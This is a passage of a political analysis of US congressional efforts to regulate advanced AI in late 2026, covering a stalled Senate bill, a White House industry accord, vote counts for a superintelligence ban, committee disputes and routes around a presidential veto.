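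The advocates' disagreement over a ban explains very little. Safety groups appear only in the second row, where they complained that the draft might leave the industry to police itself, an objection that supporters of a ban and supporters of audits could both make. The letter that 20 organisations sent to the Senate leaders on 16 September asked for a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, while the negotiators were discussing a bill that would override some state laws. If advocates hindered the talks, the best evidence suggests that they did so through a demand they shared.

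No senator is reported to have left the talks because some groups wanted a ban, and no group seeking a ban is known to have lobbied against the draft. Nothing connects Paul's and Cruz's objections to the advocates. Evidence from private conversations could change these findings, but a united movement would still have faced Trump's veto.

Disagreements among advocates do seem to have affected the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call reported that the bill was unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats because it would preempt state laws. But that dispute was mainly among people who want regulation.

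Congress also fails to pass technology bills that don't involve the dispute over superintelligence. AP notes that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled, and that little came of a 2024 Senate report recommending $32 billion for AI development and safeguards. Asked about the prospects for AI rules, Florida Republican Rick Scott replied, "Have we gotten election security done?"

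### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day the stall became public, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to measures such as internal and external safety audits, and the text left open the possibility of future regulation, the Associated Press reported. The talks had already stopped by then, so the accord cannot have caused the stall.

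The accord could still have reduced the pressure for a law afterwards. Johnson had said in mid-September that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House, and a signed agreement allowed both men to say they had acted. However, no lawmaker is on record as rejecting a bill on the grounds that the accord made it unnecessary.

The accord might even help the regulation camp. Before the accord, Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some informal testing and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, thought the industry should regulate itself first and that Congress could then turn some of the industry's rules into law. Republicans like these can now propose making the promised audits compulsory. The accord helps supporters of a ban much less, because the companies agreed to checks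 on how they build advanced AI but did not agree to stop building it.

### The lame-duck weeks

In late November, Jay Obernolte said that House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill before the new Congress met on 3 January. The bill, which he had co-written that summer, would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Ted Lieu also wanted his AI Kill Switch Act passed before January. He called it "a common sense idea", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

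The election gave Republicans a reason to pass a bill before January, when they would have less control over its text. Democrats had a reason to wait, because in January the party could refuse preemption. They could expect a better text by waiting, but not a better chance of Trump's signature, because his veto would be just as strong.

Cruz seemed to have given up on reaching agreement during the lame-duck session. In November he said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. On 4 December the Associated Press reported that there was still no consensus on which ideas a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. Bernie Sanders had told the Senate that week that AI development should be treated as a national emergency.

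### The numbers from January

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to their 44, according to the 1 December count by Lau and colleagues. The Senate total includes independents who sit with the Democrats, such as Sanders. The House totals leave three of the 435 seats uncounted.

A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House if every member votes, so Democrats could lose 41 of their own votes and still pass one. In the Senate, they need four Republicans to reach 60. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House, or 28 in the House if they won all three remaining House seats.

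A ban needs one more Republican vote for each Democrat who votes against it. Nobody has published a count of how Democrats would vote, so the second row of this table assumes, purely for illustration, that 10 Democratic senators and 50 House Democrats would oppose a ban.

| Bill | Republican senators to reach 60 | Republican senators to override a veto | House Republicans to pass | House Republicans to override a veto |
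|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Democrats in favour | 4 | 11 | 0 | 31 |
| Ban, with the assumed defections | 14 | 21 | 9 | 81 |

On that assumption, overriding a Trump veto of a ban would take the votes of nearly half the Republicans in each chamber. The assumption may be too pessimistic, but some Democrats would probably vote against a ban. Warner dismisses talk of extinction, and Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, has rejected even a slowdown.

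A milder bill could plausibly get 60 votes. Hawley, Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee have led Republican efforts to act on AI, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. With Thune and Cruz, that makes five Republicans, one more than the Democrats need, but Blackburn has been running for governor and may leave the Senate. The five have also supported different measures: Hawley and Blackburn want government testing, Kennedy wants a kill switch run by companies, and Thune and Cruz were negotiating a duty of care with preemption. They would have to agree on one text, and overriding a veto would still take at least six more Republicans.

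This arithmetic helps explain why the trade over preemption keeps coming up. If Trump would sign a bill in exchange for preemption, it would need only 60 votes in the Senate, not 67. Seven Democratic senators could then refuse to support it, and it would still need only 11 Republicans, the same number an override would need with every Democrat in favor. In the House, the sponsors could lose 72 Democrats and still need no more Republicans than an override would. So preemption could be worth losing many votes on the left, but only if Trump signed.

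Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests another way to get a bill signed. He told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the March framework in which the White House asked Congress, among other things, to protect children and keep electricity costs from surging. He doubts they could easily do this while convincing voters that a bill addressed all their concerns.

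### Who supports which bill

The table lists the members named as sponsors or cosponsors in bill announcements and press reports. A missing name does not mean that the member opposes the bill.

| Bill | Named supporters | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Greg Casar, Ro Khanna, Yassamin Ansari | Democrats and an independent |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with 11 cosponsors by mid-November | Both |
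| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Hawley, Blumenthal, Blackburn | Both |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Both |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | Republican |

The named supporters of the ban all caucus with the Democrats, and one of them, Casar, leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bipartisan House bills in the table seek to regulate AI, as does the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the Senate. No named supporter of the ban is also listed as supporting any of the other bills, but so few names are available that there could be some overlap.

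Members can support both a ban and regulation, since they can cosponsor as many bills as they like and most of these proposals could operate together. Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1", The Standard reported. Khanna supports the ban and plans a separate bill on recursive self-improvement. Trahan told the Pro-Human Assembly, where Sanders also spoke, that her bill should "just be the start".

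Congressional leaders have to choose between the bills when they decide which one gets a hearing or a vote. The bills would also give the lead role to different agencies. If Congress set up a strong regulator inside an existing department, supporters of the ban would have a harder time arguing for a new agency, though they could try to amend that regulator's powers instead.

### A new caucus and an argument over committees

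On 19 November, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Moran, a Texas Republican. Whitesides' office called the group bipartisan and the first of its kind in its press release, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). Even if all seven return in January and vote to override a veto, the House would need about 24 more votes.

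The caucus plans to promote AI safety bills and, after an incident, to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers together. These plans suit the regulation camp better than the prohibition camp, particularly since Whitesides wants "targeted" solutions that do not endanger innovation. But a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, so its members still have to persuade the committees.

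The bills are split among several committees. House leaders sent the ban to Oversight and Government Reform, the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce and to Science, and the kill-switch bill to Homeland Security. In the Senate, the ban went to Commerce, where Cantwell is in line to become chair. A committee chair can stall a bill by not scheduling it.

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a Senate select committee to consolidate discussion of AI. He was withholding his vote in the contest for Democratic leader and wanted the winner to have a "day one plan for responsible regulation". Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, one of the two candidates, backed a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden wanted details, and Sanders did not endorse the idea. Cruz said that moving AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", WFTV reported.

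Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December, and he has not said whether he supports a new committee. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions.

A select committee would help whichever camp held more of its seats. It would need the power to send bills to the floor, because otherwise it could only investigate. Sanders has another reason for caution. He is likely to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, where he could hold hearings on AI's effects on workers, and a new committee might take over that subject.

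Advocacy groups have mostly tried to influence who gets the existing chairs. Two days after the election, more than 50 of them asked Schumer and Jeffries to appoint people who supported binding safeguards, opposed preemption of stronger state laws and refused money from the industry's super PACs. The organisers included Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Demand Progress, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. Groups can make these requests without agreeing about a ban. If granted, the requests would make it harder for chairs to offer preemption in exchange for a law that Trump would sign.

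### Ways around a veto

Wiblin expects overriding a veto to be very hard, at least until members become more worried about AI. His plan for the new Congress therefore starts with four things it could do without an override: pass measures both parties already like, attach provisions to must-pass bills, question nominees, and hold hearings.

The popular measures suit the regulation camp best. Wiblin thinks there may be large majorities for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches, and he expects wide support for making companies protect their models from theft. A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This could attract Republicans who worry mainly about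 bioweapons and hackers.

Wide support can also mean that a bill does little. Broadband Breakfast points out that Lieu's bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. The bill was written in response to the Hugging Face breach, but it probably would not have covered that breach, which began inside a test with an unreleased model. The prohibition camp can support a kill switch without giving up much, apart from its usual worry about weak laws.

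Must-pass bills are useful because a president who vetoes one also blocks money or policy that he wants. Wiblin would use them to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. But Trump still vetoed one, the annual defence bill, in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law shielding internet platforms from liability, and Congress overrode the veto.

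The defence bill under negotiation in late 2026 was more likely to include chip controls than safety tests. Lau and colleagues reported that Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions, and that one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such restrictions could be useful to both camps. Many supporters of regulation already want export controls, and Wiblin thinks they would strengthen America's negotiating position if it ever sought a treaty. But they would not stop an American company from building superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would be a very large addition to a defence bill, and opponents of state laws can also try to add their own provisions to such a bill, as they did in late 2025.

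Nominations require only a simple majority, so 51 of the 56 Senate Democrats could reject a nominee. Senators could refuse to confirm officials who would not enforce safety rules, or delay confirming nominees until they made promises about testing. This power again suits the regulation camp, which needs competent people to run its programmes, but Wiblin considers it the least important of the four.

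Hearings may be the best option for the prohibition camp because they need neither Republican votes nor a president's signature. Wiblin wants company staff to say under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they use, and what evidence they have that more recursive self-improvement is safe. Their answers could support a ban or show supporters of regulation where audits are failing. Some Republicans are also willing to investigate. In September, Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the hacking.

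Democrats will have many other subjects competing for that time. The tracker in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes late-November demands for answers about Nvidia's chips reaching China and the government's use of surveillance technology. Casar, the ban's House sponsor, joined 36 other Democrats in asking for an investigation of Google's reported plan to cut schools off from its search engine if they disable AI for students.

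Wiblin does not think these four routes will be enough. He wants to slow the race while AI systems are near human level, so that companies can check their work and improve alignment. He doubts Congress would pass strong enough rules, so he wants California to act in the meantime. He thinks it will probably take another event at least as shocking as the July hack to change Trump's mind or win enough votes to override him.

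He advises people to draft legislation now, because after such an event politicians would be angrier, less expert and under much more public pressure. He expects informed groups to rally around the simple message "ban superintelligence". That would favor whoever already had a workable bill, and the Sanders–Casar bill and ControlAI's draft are both available. But the slogan does not define superintelligence, and Congress might have only days to agree on a definition.

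Congress has sometimes moved quickly in a crisis, as it did in the financial collapse of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Warner told AP, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The July hack alarmed members of both parties. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, but the bill was still in committee in late November.
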